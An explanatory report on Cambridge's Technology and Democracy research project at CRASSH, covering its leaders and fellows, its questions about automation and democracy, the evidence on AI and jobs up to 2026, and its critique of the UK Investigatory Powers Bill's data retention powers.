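# The Technology and Democracy Project at CRASSH, University of Cambridge

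## Who ran the project, what it asked and how it worked

The Technology and Democracy project was a small research group at the University of Cambridge that studied how digital technology affects democratic societies. It ran from 2014 to 2017, led by the political theorist David Runciman and the technology writer John Naughton. Most of its work dealt with job automation, surveillance, and the power of large technology companies. It held public events, sent evidence to Parliament, and published newspaper essays and a few academic papers.

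The project was based at the Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities, or CRASSH, which Cambridge founded in 2001 to start conversations across its faculties and build links with the sciences. The University of Cambridge's *Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH)* reports that the centre holds more than 300 events a year. The project also favoured events, producing many more talks than papers.

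### Two leaders and a small team

CRASSH's page for the project lists Runciman and Naughton together as leaders, and the university's first job advertisement for the project described them as co-directors. CRASSH's entry for Runciman's 2018 book *How Democracy Ends* calls him "Project Leader", which could suggest that he ran the project alone.

Runciman came to the subject from the history of democracy. He was Professor of Politics at Cambridge, wrote regularly for the *London Review of Books*, and had already published *The Confidence Trap*, a history of democracy in crisis. Naughton trained as a systems engineer. According to his staff biography at the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, he holds an emeritus chair at the Open University, where his field was the public understanding of technology, and writes a technology column for the British Sunday newspaper *The Observer*. His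 book *A Brief History of the Future* (2000) recounts the origins of the internet. In his blog post *Technology and democracy*, Naughton said his main question was what the internet is doing to politics, and thereby to democracy.

Runciman and Naughton often worked by conversation. In *John Naughton on Facebook in Politics, Edward Snowden, & Surveillance*, a University of Cambridge podcast from a British general election campaign (apparently 2015), Runciman interviewed Naughton, who thought the internet seemed to be missing from the election altogether. By September 2016, while the project was still running, Naughton was writing in *The Observer* about Russian hacking of the American election as the most extreme case of the internet changing politics.

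The university advertised two full-time postdoctoral posts in September 2014, and Clark (2014), in *Tech & Democracy*, forwarded the notice to a mailing list. One postdoc was to work on the history of technology and communications and write a historically informed assessment of what digital technologies mean for democracy. The other was to work on surveillance, media and politics and analyse the political economy of a networked society.

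The two research fellows, Daniel Wilson and Nóra Ní Loideain, fit those descriptions closely. Wilson is a historian of modern Britain, specialising in science and technology. His Queen Mary University of London profile, *Dr Daniel Wilson*, describes the project as "an inquiry into the politics of the digital". Ní Loideain is a lawyer. According to CRASSH's *Nora Ni Loideain*, her Cambridge doctorate examined how the right to privacy applied to the EU's Data Retention Directive, which required the mass storage of records about Europeans' communications. Before her doctorate, she clerked for the Irish Supreme Court and worked for Ireland's Director of Public Prosecutions.

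Five visiting fellows joined them. David Vincent, a British social historian, was finishing *Privacy: A Short History*, and Charles Arthur had been technology editor of *The Guardian*. The other three came from American universities in the spring and early summer of 2017. Christena Nippert-Eng, a sociologist at Indiana University, studies privacy in everyday life. Lawrence Quill, a political scientist at San Jose State University, had written *Secrets and Democracy*. Frank Pasquale, a law professor at the University of Maryland, had written *The Black Box Society*, about the hidden workings of search engines, reputation scoring and finance.

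### The six questions and the Gutenberg comparison

On the project's page, CRASSH set out six sets of questions, which run in substance as follows:

1. Are we living through a "third industrial revolution", comparable to earlier technological upheavals?
2. How do digital technologies differ from earlier disruptive forces, and are they increasing inequality?
3. Will computing and advanced robotics displace many kinds of middle-class job, and if so, how will democracies cope?
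4. What does pervasive surveillance by governments and corporations mean for democracy, and can privacy and personal data survive it?
5. Is technology developing too fast for society to absorb the disruption, and how could societies become more adaptable?
6. How can lawmakers and regulators close the gap between their own pace and that of technical change?

The first question requires historical comparison, the third a forecast, and the last institutional design. Two of the questions, on inequality and on jobs, are largely economic, and the team had no economist, so it depended on invited speakers for much of that expertise. No question is devoted to the power of technology companies, which comes up only in the one about surveillance and in the preamble's mention of "powerful new global corporations". But corporate power became a main strand of the project almost at once. Naughton lectured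 on it in June 2015, at the third event on the project's list, and a conference on the same theme, *The Power Switch*, followed in March 2017.

The project's questions draw on a comparison with printing. CRASSH describes the digital revolution, meaning the combined effect of the personal computer, the internet and the mobile phone, as the most comprehensive change in the information environment since Johannes Gutenberg's movable type. The internet became a mainstream medium in 1993, so people in the mid-2010s were about as far into their revolution as the citizens of Mainz, Gutenberg's city, were in 1477. Those citizens had lived with printed books for two decades and could have had no idea how printing would shape the next 400 years. By analogy, CRASSH argues, people today know little about the digital future.

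The analogy works well enough as a warning against confident prediction, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim of scale just before it. If nobody two decades into such a change can tell where it leads, nobody can yet know that the internet is as important as the printing press. The analogy also depends on counting from 1993. Counting from the internet's technical beginnings, which CRASSH put at just over 40 years earlier, would move the matching date in Mainz to the 1490s.

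A second statement of purpose, which CRASSH published with Ní Loideain's profile, is more sceptical. According to the statement, people have repeatedly seen the new technology of their time as unique, and the digital revolution has attracted unusually strong claims of this sort, both hopeful and fearful. The project would test those claims by historical comparison, asking whether "we have been here before" and in which ways. It aimed to produce tools for thinking about the effects of digital technology on democracy.

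Runciman later gave an example of how the method might work. Shortly before *How Democracy Ends* came out, he wrote in the Cambridge alumni magazine that many of people's fears about robots, as heartless and extremely capable machines without a conscience, are ones they have had about corporations for hundreds of years. He thought that people drew on too much history when they worried about politics and too little when they worried about technology. His rule of thumb was to look for what is new where the historical parallels seem strongest, and to look for more history where everything seems new. The rule does not settle which history to use, and this matters because a reader who starts from the printing press will expect surprises, while one who starts from the corporation will expect a familiar problem of control, with some familiar legal remedies.

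### Its place in the Centre for Digital Knowledge

The project was administratively one of three parts of the Cambridge Centre for Digital Knowledge, along with the Concept Lab and a Digital Society project. The centre grew out of the digital humanities, which apply computing to subjects such as literature and history. CRASSH said this field had passed through two phases, first digitising old materials and then becoming a discipline with its own working practices. The centre was to begin a third, in which scholars would use digital tools to reach new forms of understanding. The centre had two strands, "digital epistemology" (what counts as knowledge in a digital age) and "digital society".

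The literary scholar Alan Liu attended a planning session on the epistemology strand in May 2014 and sent Cambridge advice afterwards. In *Theses on the Epistemology of the Digital*, Liu (2014) noted that most people think of the digital as a social, political, cultural or economic change, and hardly ever as a change in knowledge. He therefore urged the centre to concentrate on knowledge. The Technology and Democracy project, with its interest in jobs, spying and monopolies, plainly dealt with the other kinds of change. Its link to the centre seems to have been mostly organisational, through shared termly workshops for research staff. According to Liu, the centre later became the Concept Lab.

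Liu also suggested that the centre produce a model that other institutions could copy without the money and "A-list" guest speakers of a university like Cambridge. He wanted it to balance each showpiece event with something more open, such as a workshop for beginners. The project's programme leaned towards showpiece events, with guests including the publisher Tim O'Reilly and the broadcaster Paul Mason, although the project also made recordings freely available.

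### Dates and money

The sources disagree about when the project ran. Naughton's biography at the Minderoo Centre calls it a two-year project and gives 2014 to 2016. CRASSH gives 2014 to 2017, and the other evidence supports the longer span. The posts were advertised in September 2014, with funding until 30 September 2017 "in the first instance". The listed events run from 12 May 2015 to 24 November 2017, with eight in each calendar year, so a third of them took place after the biography's end date. The shorter dates may reflect an original plan or a slip of memory.

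CRASSH described the project as "philanthropically-supported" but did not name the donor, and neither did the job advertisement. The Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, is easily mistaken for the donor because it funded Conspiracy and Democracy, a separate CRASSH project that Runciman and Naughton led with the historian Richard Evans. The two projects overlapped for most of their duration. Conspiracy and Democracy ran from 2013 to 2018 and studied why conspiracy theories persist and what they reveal about trust in democratic societies.

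### What the project produced

Events make up the largest part of the record. CRASSH lists 24 of them, from single lectures and lunchtime workshops to day-long meetings such as the January 2016 symposium on white-collar jobs. The project often organised an event around a book. The last event, in November 2017, was about *Pax Technica*, a study of internet-connected devices by the Oxford scholar Philip Howard. The project invited Howard to give the keynote, and three panels then discussed parts of his argument. The university's media service holds the recordings in CRASSH's *Technology and Democracy* (2015), a collection of 43 items. There are more recordings than events because the organisers filed the longer meetings by panel or by speaker. The collection's entry still has the placeholder "Needs a description" instead of an introduction.

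The list of written work contains four journal articles: two by Ní Loideain on European privacy law, one by Naughton on the evolution of the internet, and one by Wilson on the economist J. A. Hobson and the "machinery question", an older debate about what machines do to workers. Wilson's article appeared in his journal's second issue of 2015, months after the university advertised his post, so he had probably done most of the research beforehand. The evidence to Parliament consists mainly of Ní Loideain's work on the Investigatory Powers Bill, a surveillance bill that the British government published in draft in November 2015. Naughton also made a submission to a House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence in September 2017. He wrote most of the journalism, including five pieces for *The Observer*.

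Four of the five items under Runciman's name have little to do with technology. Three are book reviews for the *London Review of Books*, covering a life of Tony Blair, a life of Margaret Thatcher and the economics of climate change. The fourth is a conference panel and interview about political leadership. In the fifth, a public lecture of November 2017 titled *Democracy is feeling the strain everywhere*, Runciman argued that if democracy fails this century, it will not fail as it did in the 1930s. He gave the rise of digital technology as one of the reasons, along with the decline of violence and the ageing of societies. He treated technology at length in the book that followed, *How Democracy Ends* (Runciman, 2018), where "Technological takeover!" is the third of four main chapters. Counting the five items would therefore overstate how much he wrote on the project's subject and leave out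 this chapter.

This way of working suited some of the six questions better than others. A symposium can bring lawyers and computer scientists together while a bill can still be amended, and a columnist can respond to an election within weeks. Historical comparison can show that a supposedly new fear is an old one. But these methods don't produce measurements, and CRASSH lists no surveys, experiments or datasets among the project's outputs, although the 2014 advertisement had asked the research fellows to maintain a repository of data and publications. The project could collect and criticise other people's estimates of how many jobs machines would take, or of how far social media moves votes, but it had no estimates of its own. Conspiracy and Democracy, which had much the same leadership, did gather opinion data. The Trust & Technology Initiative's *Democracy in the Time of the Internet*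 mentions a poll that YouGov conducted for that project.

Lectures at project events represent the speakers' views rather than the project's, and the speakers disagreed with one another. CRASSH lists no final report or jointly written book setting out the group's conclusions. The nearest thing to a collective position is the parliamentary evidence on surveillance, some of which was submitted in the project's name.

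### The Minderoo Centre

Naughton continued to work on this theme at CRASSH. According to his website, he and Steven Connor, then the director of CRASSH, co-founded the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy in 2020 with five years of funding from the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropic organisation. The centre formally opened in September 2021, which is why some registers list 2021 as its founding year.

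The Trust & Technology Initiative's *The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy (MCTD) at CRASSH* set out a plan that stayed close to the older project's interests, with research on the future of work and on what digital technologies imply for constitutional democracy. The plan added the environmental harm caused by digital technology, trust and accountability in the industry, and training for journalists in partnership with large British news organisations. It also proposed to find and encourage uses of technology that might revitalise democracy. The four research themes in the centre's *Annual report 2021-2022* (2022) are public understanding, work, the environment and trust, and do not include that aim.

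By then the centre had a core team of eight under Gina Neff, its executive director. Like the older project, it worked with Parliament. In October 2021 it ran a workshop on the draft Online Safety Bill with the committee examining the bill. The 32 attendees included officials, regulators and company representatives. Naughton chaired the advisory board. Runciman was also a member, though the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *David Runciman* now lists him as a former member.

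The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy was still operating in late 2026. Its June 2026 register entry in Mapping the Arts and Humanities lists it as active, with CRASSH as its parent body, and its website advertises events for the autumn term. The centre is more outspoken than the earlier project, which asked what digital technology meant for democracy. It starts from the belief that the uncontrolled accumulation of power by technology companies is a major threat to democracy and the natural environment.

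## Automation, the middle class and democracy

The project's first subject was automation. The project opened on 12 May 2015 with a seminar on which jobs computers could take over, and in January 2016 it held a half-day symposium on how this might affect politics. The symposium announcement, CRASSH's *Technological Displacement of White-Collar Employment* (2016), is the fullest statement of the project's argument.

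The argument is that combinatorial innovation, here the combination of faster processors, big data, sensors, digital mapping and machine learning, lets machines do non-repetitive work that requires some thought. Large numbers of white-collar jobs could therefore disappear faster than people can find new kinds of work. The argument also holds that a stable middle class is "a prerequisite for a viable democracy", so losing these jobs could put democracy at risk.

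The project gave reasons to expect that machines would do middle-class work and to fear that jobs would go quickly, though it drew heavily on one study. CRASSH was cautious about the forecast, saying that nobody could yet tell whether the sceptics were right, and that the possibility deserved attention even if it was less likely than enthusiasts believed. It is sensible to pay attention to an unlikely disaster, but the project needed a reason to think that the outcome would be a disaster. Its reason was that democracy needs a stable middle class, which it asserted without argument.

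CRASSH also conflated a type of work with a social class by treating "white-collar" and "middle-class" as the British and American names for the same jobs. The University of Cambridge's listing for the same symposium is titled *Technological displacement of middle-class employment* (2016). But many office workers earn little and some manual trades pay well, so evidence that computers can do clerical work doesn't by itself show that the middle class will shrink.

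### What the 47 per cent means

Michael Osborne, an Oxford researcher in machine learning, gave the first seminar. He and his colleague Carl Benedikt Frey had written the study that the project relied on most. *The Future of Employment* (2013) estimated that 47 per cent of American employment was at high risk of computerisation.

They began with O\*NET, a database built for the US Department of Labor that describes the tasks and skills of each occupation, and matched it to official employment figures for 702 occupations. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 of these by hand, choosing only the ones they felt surest about. An occupation got a 1 if they judged that computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise.

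To score the rest, they chose nine O\*NET variables that measure three things machines did badly at the time:

- perception and manipulation (finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and work in cramped spaces)
- creative intelligence (originality and knowledge of fine arts)
- social intelligence (perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others)

Frey and Osborne then used a statistical model, a Gaussian process classifier, to relate these variables to the 70 hand labels. The model gave every occupation an "automatability" score, *f*, and converted it into a probability using the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)). A score of zero gives a probability of one half, and higher scores bring it closer to 1. Frey and Osborne classed occupations with a probability above 0.7 as high-risk and those below 0.3 as low-risk. In 2010, high-risk occupations accounted for 47 per cent of all employment,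 or about 65 million jobs, medium-risk ones for 19 per cent and low-risk ones for 33 per cent.

CRASSH got this figure wrong twice. *Technology at Work* (2015), its announcement for Osborne's seminar, gave it as 47 per cent of "US job categories", and the symposium announcement gave it as 47 per cent of the 702 categories. A count of categories would give an occupation with a few thousand workers the same weight as one with millions. The seminar announcement also gave a period of two decades, whereas Frey and Osborne had written of an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two".

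The 47 per cent is not a forecast of job losses. Frey and Osborne said they did not try to estimate how many jobs employers would automate, since that depends on wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public acceptance. They also left out new jobs the technology might create. Their main check on the model was to train it on half of the hand labels and see how well it predicted the other half. It scored 0.894 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that the researchers labelled occupations consistently, but it can't show that the labels were correct.

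Frey and Osborne's study supports the project's concern about clerical jobs much better than its concern about the professions. It found that the risk of automation fell as wages and education rose. Office and administrative staff were mostly at high risk, along with drivers, production workers and cashiers. Most managers, teachers and health workers were at low risk, as were lawyers, though paralegals were at high risk. The study also fits awkwardly with an argument about the middle class, because Frey and Osborne expected computers, which had been reducing middle-income work for decades, to replace mainly low-paid workers in future.

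Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) made the best-known objection in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, arguing that machines automate tasks rather than whole occupations, and that people with the same job title often do different things. Allowing for this variation, they estimated that 9 per cent of jobs were automatable on average across 21 countries, from 6 per cent in Korea to 12 per cent in Austria. The American figure was also 9 per cent, according to OnLabor's *New OECD study finds lower job threat from robots*, so comparing different countries does not explain the gap with Frey and Osborne's estimate.

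Frey and Osborne had partly anticipated this, writing that their estimates did not capture variation within occupations. Their strict rule for hand-labelling, which required every task to be automatable, also partly answers the criticism, but they applied it to general job descriptions and used the model to score the other 632 occupations. A better reply is that an employer can cut staff without automating anyone's whole job. If software does half the work of ten bookkeepers, the firm may keep five. Job losses could therefore exceed the 9 per cent figure, though the 47 per cent figure is not a prediction of them either.

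### Could workers move in time?

Naughton responded to Osborne's talk the same day in *Technology and the future of work* (2015), a post on his blog, Memex. He began with the standard objection from historians and economists that new technology destroys jobs but also draws companies into newly productive industries, where they hire people. On his reading of Frey and Osborne, this time might be different for two reasons. Automation was moving into the cognitive, non-routine work that displaced workers could once turn to. Combinatorial innovation, a term he took from Brian Arthur, was also making the pace of change exponential, so people would no longer be able to move into new fields quickly enough.

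The second reason is weaker. It compares the speed of automation with the speed at which workers change occupations, but Naughton offered no evidence on the latter. Frey and Osborne's paper also gives it little support. They predicted that a first wave of automation would be followed by a "technological plateau" while engineers struggled to automate tasks that require dexterity, creativity or social skills. Such a slowdown would give workers more time to adjust.

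Frey and Osborne's historical survey gives a better reason to worry. They cite research that British real wages stagnated in the first half of the nineteenth century while output per worker grew, and that wages caught up only later. Other historians find that wages rose faster, but if the lower estimates are right, technology can leave a generation worse off without accelerating exponentially, even if it eventually creates plenty of work.

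Naughton did not think any of this was inevitable. In the Memex post he stressed that the owners of capital would decide whether to deploy the technology, and that without some control by society the gains would go to the already rich. With better politics, those gains could pay for the leisure that the economist John Maynard Keynes had imagined for his grandchildren's generation. He found it strange that the subject had not come up once in the British election campaign, which had just ended. His view complicates the project's argument, because it makes democracy both what is at risk and the main means of limiting the damage. A country whose politics already works badly would be less able to manage automation, whatever the size of its middle class.

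History offers some support for Frey and Osborne's conclusion that the balance between protecting jobs and adopting machines largely reflects who holds power. They recount that Elizabeth I refused William Lee a patent for his knitting machine in 1589, out of concern for the hand-knitters. By the time of the Luddite riots of 1811 to 1816, property owners dominated Parliament, and the government sent 12,000 men against the machine-breakers.

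Daniel Wilson, one of the project's research fellows, describes in *J. A. Hobson and the Machinery Question* (2015) how people in early nineteenth-century Britain argued about the effects of machinery on the whole of society. The debate faded as academic disciplines became more specialised, and Hobson revived it from the 1890s, treating mechanisation as an ethical problem as well as an economic one. Hobson's *The Influence of Machinery Upon Employment* (1893) begins by separating the effects of machinery on the number of workers, on how regular their employment is, and on the skill, length and intensity of their work. The 47 per cent figure concerns only the number of workers, but a society could keep all its jobs and still have a labour problem if those jobs became insecure or dull.

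Some speakers at the symposium on 19 January 2016 seem to have had these wider questions in mind. Willy Brown, a Cambridge professor of industrial relations, spoke on "Labour power, consumer power, and the degradation of work". Robert Madelin, an innovation adviser at the European Commission, asked whether people were masters of their fate in a "Tech Tsunami". Daniel Susskind, co-author of *The Future of the Professions*, spoke on "After the professions - what?", and the Dutch philosopher of science Gerard de Vries discussed the roles of politics and expertise in a "colonisation by computers". Naughton opened the afternoon and Runciman closed it. None of the four invited speakers' titles mentioned democracy or the middle class, although the project gave the link between them as its reason for holding the event.

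Frank Pasquale, one of the visiting fellows, gave a talk on automation on 25 May 2017. In the abstract, reproduced in CRASSH's *Humane Automation* (2017), he objected to the story that a machine will replace anyone whose work it can record and imitate. He thought this story rested on a narrow consumerism, since people also want to serve others and find meaning in their work. He proposed "humane automation", technology that improves workers' skills and opportunities. He said it was already taking root in many fields and that policymakers, professionals and consumers could encourage more of it.

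### The evidence on jobs in 2026

The idea that computers would move into non-routine cognitive work has held up well, though not quite as Frey and Osborne expected. They thought even conversation in plain text was hard for machines, but this is what large language models do best. As a result, many of the educated workers they had considered safe are now exposed to AI.

Mass displacement has not followed so far. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the American payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6 per cent across their sample and by about 4 per cent in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI.

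Young workers are the exception. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and base pay has changed little.

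Brynjolfsson and colleagues also separated occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks from those where it mainly complements the worker. The declines were in the first group, while employment in the second was flat or rising. This fits Pasquale's distinction, although it doesn't show that policymakers can move an occupation from one group to the other.

Whether AI caused the gap is still in dispute. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the diagnosis flawed. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) summarises part of their case, which is that exposed jobs cluster in sectors sensitive to interest rates, and that vacancies for them began to fall before ChatGPT appeared, when the US Federal Reserve was raising rates. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied that interest rates do not explain the disproportionate fall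 in entry-level hiring. In their August paper they added that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, which is a strong point against interest rates as the whole explanation. But they also report that the gap shrinks when they control for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys. They describe their findings as early indicators, not causal estimates.

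American government records show a similar pattern. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 per cent over ten quarters in the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI, mainly because firms hired less. The decline in hiring began immediately after ChatGPT's release, which is a little surprising if AI was the cause, since most firms had barely started using it.

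Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026) found in *Generative AI*, a post for the Banque de France, that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the reduction at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively was no different from that at other firms. Part of the fall in hiring may therefore reflect people staying in their jobs rather than jobs being lost.

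Results from Scandinavia are mixed. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) reports that young people in Sweden are finding it harder to get work in AI-related fields while employment of older workers rises, but it attributes the overall drop in job advertisements mainly to a weak economy. In *Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Facius and Iacono (2026) found only small and statistically insignificant effects on young Norwegians. When they repeated the analysis as if the technology had arrived earlier, they mostly found larger effects, which suggests that older trends account for at least part of the decline.

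The project was right that white-collar work would be exposed to automation, but its fear of rapid displacement has not come true. It is too early to dismiss that fear because firms' adoption of AI is still modest, a limitation the French Treasury also stresses in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026). The people affected so far are mainly those trying to enter white-collar careers. The project's argument left out the possibility that an established middle class could keep its jobs for years while its children struggle to join it.

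### From jobs to democracy

Even a large loss of jobs would threaten democracy only if democracy depended on the middle class. Aristotle thought that states with a large middle class were the best governed, but calling a middle class a "prerequisite" for democracy is too strong, since India has held competitive elections since the early 1950s, when most of its people were poor and worked on the land. The project needed only the weaker claim that an established democracy is in danger when many of its citizens suddenly lose their economic standing.

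*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reviews studies linking exposure to automation with support for right-wing populist parties. The link is puzzling because voters who lose income might be expected to support redistribution, and welfare payments do not seem to prevent the populist shift. One explanation is that people whose jobs disappear or decline also lose status and a sense of purpose, which money does not replace.

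Jacobs surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Jacobs's employer, Google DeepMind. About a quarter of workers valued their job mainly for pay and benefits. These workers took the most negative view of AI's political effects overall and had the strongest wish to dismantle existing political institutions. But among workers who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry, political pessimism and the belief that the system is "rigged" rose most steeply in those who valued work for its purpose, company or status.

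If this is right, sharing out the gains through politics, as Naughton hoped, would solve only part of the problem. Pasquale's point about meaning looks stronger, although most workers in the survey said they would leave their job if guaranteed their current salary. The results give less support to the project's focus on the middle class. Jacobs found that people's reasons for valuing work were spread evenly across income groups and between white-collar and blue-collar workers, so a threat to factory or care work might cause just as much political anger.

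The survey also suggests that political effects could precede job losses. Jacobs measured what people expected, and DG Trésor cites a 2025 poll in which 62 per cent of French people thought AI puts jobs at risk. But a single survey cannot establish whether fear of AI makes people distrust the political system or whether distrustful people are quicker to fear AI. Distrust also does not necessarily lead to democratic breakdown. A democracy can survive if voters who think the system is rigged elect a populist, support an ordinary opposition party or stay at home.

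## Surveillance, connected devices and legal oversight

Surveillance was the one subject on which the project tried to influence a law while Parliament was still debating it. On 4 November 2015 Theresa May, then Home Secretary, published a draft Investigatory Powers Bill. She intended it to replace the various statutes under which British police and intelligence agencies intercepted messages, collected data about them and hacked into computers. Parliament had about a year to act, because a 2014 emergency law that let ministers order companies to keep communications data was due to expire at the end of 2016. Ministers also had to respond to the disclosures of Edward Snowden, an American intelligence contractor who in 2013 had revealed how the US National Security Agency and its British counterpart, GCHQ, collected data on a huge scale. Three reviews in 2015 had concluded that Britain needed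 a new law.

### What the draft bill proposed

The main new power concerned internet connection records, which show the websites or online services a device connected to but not the pages its owner looked at. The Joint Committee on the Draft Investigatory Powers Bill (2016), a group of MPs and peers appointed by Parliament to examine the draft, described two problems the Home Office hoped these records would solve. Police who have the internet address behind a message often can't tell who sent it, because everyone using a café's wifi may share one address. They may also be unable to tell which service a suspect used, because one server can host many. Under the draft, the Home Secretary could order companies to keep these records for all their customers, not just suspects, for up to 12 months.

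Most of the other powers already existed, although ministers had only recently admitted to some of them. The main ones stood as follows in the draft:

| Power | What it would allow | Who would approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted interception | Reading or listening to particular people's communications | A minister and a judicial commissioner |
| Equipment interference (state hacking) | Covertly taking data from computers and other devices | A minister, or a chief constable for the police, and a judicial commissioner |
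| Bulk powers | Intelligence agencies intercepting, hacking or collecting communications data in bulk, and holding large sets of personal data | A minister and a judicial commissioner |
| Data retention notices | Making companies store communications data, including internet connection records | A minister |
| Technical capability notices | Making companies able to help with surveillance, for example by removing encryption | A minister |

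The double lock required a judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, to approve a minister's warrant before it took effect, except in urgent cases. David Anderson, the government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, welcomed it as the first such requirement since the seventeenth century. Critics doubted it would achieve much, because the judges would apply the principles of judicial review to the minister's decision rather than decide the matter afresh. The campaign groups Liberty and Big Brother Watch called it a "rubber-stamping exercise".

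The double lock did not cover internet connection records. A senior official in the public body that wanted the records could authorise access if they were not working on the case.

### Ní Loideain on 12-month retention

Nóra Ní Loideain, the lawyer on the project's staff, published a detailed criticism of the draft on 17 November 2015. In openDemocracy's *The UK Investigatory Powers Bill*, she assessed it under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A surveillance power has to pass three tests:

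- **Legality:** the law must be public, and clear enough for people to foresee when the authorities may use the power.
- **Necessity:** the state must have a legitimate aim, such as national security, and a "pressing social need". The European Court of Human Rights treats "necessary" as a stricter word than "reasonable" or "desirable".
- **Proportionality:** the intrusion must be no greater than that need requires, with effective safeguards against abuse.

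Ní Loideain thought the draft did fairly well on legality. It put most of the powers in one statute, which all three reviews had wanted, and replaced three oversight bodies with a single Investigatory Powers Commissioner. She also welcomed the exclusion of local authorities from internet connection records. But she pointed out that the government had brought policy documents on bulk data into force on the day it published the bill, before Parliament could debate them. Publishing the rules in 2015 did not make earlier secret practice lawful, because the European Court has held since 1984 that the law must be clear when the state uses the power.

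On necessity, she accepted that the Home Office had explained in some detail how the records could help identify people involved in terrorism, fraud or drug trafficking. Her main objection concerned proportionality. The government's case for keeping the records for 12 months rested chiefly on two studies. One examined 6,025 referrals from an American centre for missing and exploited children over nine months, to see how far the police could investigate them. The other looked at the mobile devices of about 600 suspects in serious crime investigations, to show how commonly the suspects used online services. The Home Office did not say what period the second study covered and cited no findings from countries with similar laws.

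Both studies dealt with serious crime, but the draft would let 46 public authorities, including a food safety regulator, obtain communications data for purposes including collecting tax and protecting public health. Ní Loideain asked for evidence that all these bodies needed a year of people's browsing history, which could reveal a person's health, politics, religion or sex life. Storing the data was also risky, as hackers had just obtained the personal details of 156,959 customers of the telecoms company TalkTalk.

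When an MP asked May why she had chosen 12 months, she cited *Digital Rights Ireland*, the 2014 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice struck down the Data Retention Directive. This was a poor answer because, as Ní Loideain noted, the court endorsed no particular period and said that any period must rest on "objective criteria". A study showing that suspects use messaging apps can't settle whether records should be kept for six months or twelve. To choose, Parliament needed to know how old records usually are when investigators ask for them, and how many cases fail because older ones no longer exist.

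In her argument about the 46 authorities, Ní Loideain did not mention that the draft allowed access to internet connection records for only three purposes, broadly to find out who had used a service, which communications service a person had used, or whether someone had reached illegal material. This limit would have stopped an official from browsing a taxpayer's history, although it did not confine the power to serious crime.

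She proposed modest changes. She wanted judicial commissioners to take over authorisation decisions from very small public bodies, which were allowed to ignore the rule that the authorising official must be independent of the investigation. She asked Parliament to review the secrecy imposed on companies because she feared it would stop them from telling the commissioner about improper orders. She also wanted ministers to set up the Privacy and Civil Liberties Board, which Parliament had provided for earlier in 2015, to bring computer scientists, lawyers and former intelligence officials into the oversight system.

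### The government's case

The Home Office argued that it was restoring a capability rather than extending one. Phone companies had long kept records of who called whom, and the police were losing this information as people moved to internet services. Public bodies made about 500,000 requests for communications data a year. The Crown Prosecution Service told the Joint Committee that it used such data in 95 per cent of serious and organised crime prosecutions. HM Revenue and Customs had made just over 10,000 requests in a year, supporting 560 investigations, and said that cases combining the data with interception had prevented about £2 billion in losses.

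The tax figures are a partial answer to Ní Loideain, since they show that a body outside the police can have serious uses for communications data. But they cover data that investigators already had. They don't show how much browsing records would add, or how much the second six months of storage would add to the first.

Theresa May compared internet connection records to an itemised phone bill. In the Joint Committee on the Draft Investigatory Powers Bill's *Oral evidence* (2015), two academics explained why this was misleading. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge professor of security engineering, said the police could ask for every website that two suspects had both visited in a month, and then for the names of everyone else who had visited those sites. Paul Bernal, a law lecturer at the University of East Anglia, argued that people now used the internet for shopping, dating and research as well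 as communication, so a legal power with the same wording had become far more intrusive.

David Omand, a former director of GCHQ, disagreed with Anderson. He said that ordinary officers could not simply make such a request, because the bill required a specialist contact point and independent agreement. He saw the bill as the culmination of a 500-year effort to bring secret surveillance under the rule of law. His historical point is strong, and Ní Loideain had also welcomed the bill's greater openness, but a law can make surveillance powers public and still make them too broad.

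### "Oversight or Theatre?"

The project held a day-long symposium on the bill at Churchill College, Cambridge, on 5 February 2016. Its five panels covered oversight, internet connection records, equipment interference, proportionality and the duties imposed on companies. In CRASSH's announcement, *Oversight or Theatre?* (2016), the organisers said they hoped the discussion could inform public debate and parliamentary scrutiny.

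Two of the speakers, Ross Anderson and Adrian Kennard, had given oral evidence on the bill to the Joint Committee in December. Anderson took part in the panel on hacking. Kennard, who ran a small internet provider, spoke about the duties on companies, and Julian Huppert, a former Liberal Democrat MP, joined him. In an article that IBTimes UK reported, Huppert called the evidence for the powers "thin indeed". The programme listed no speaker from the Home Office, the police or the intelligence agencies.

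The symposium also came too late to influence the Joint Committee's report, which the committee had agreed two days earlier and published on 11 February. Anything new from the symposium could affect only the later stages of the bill.

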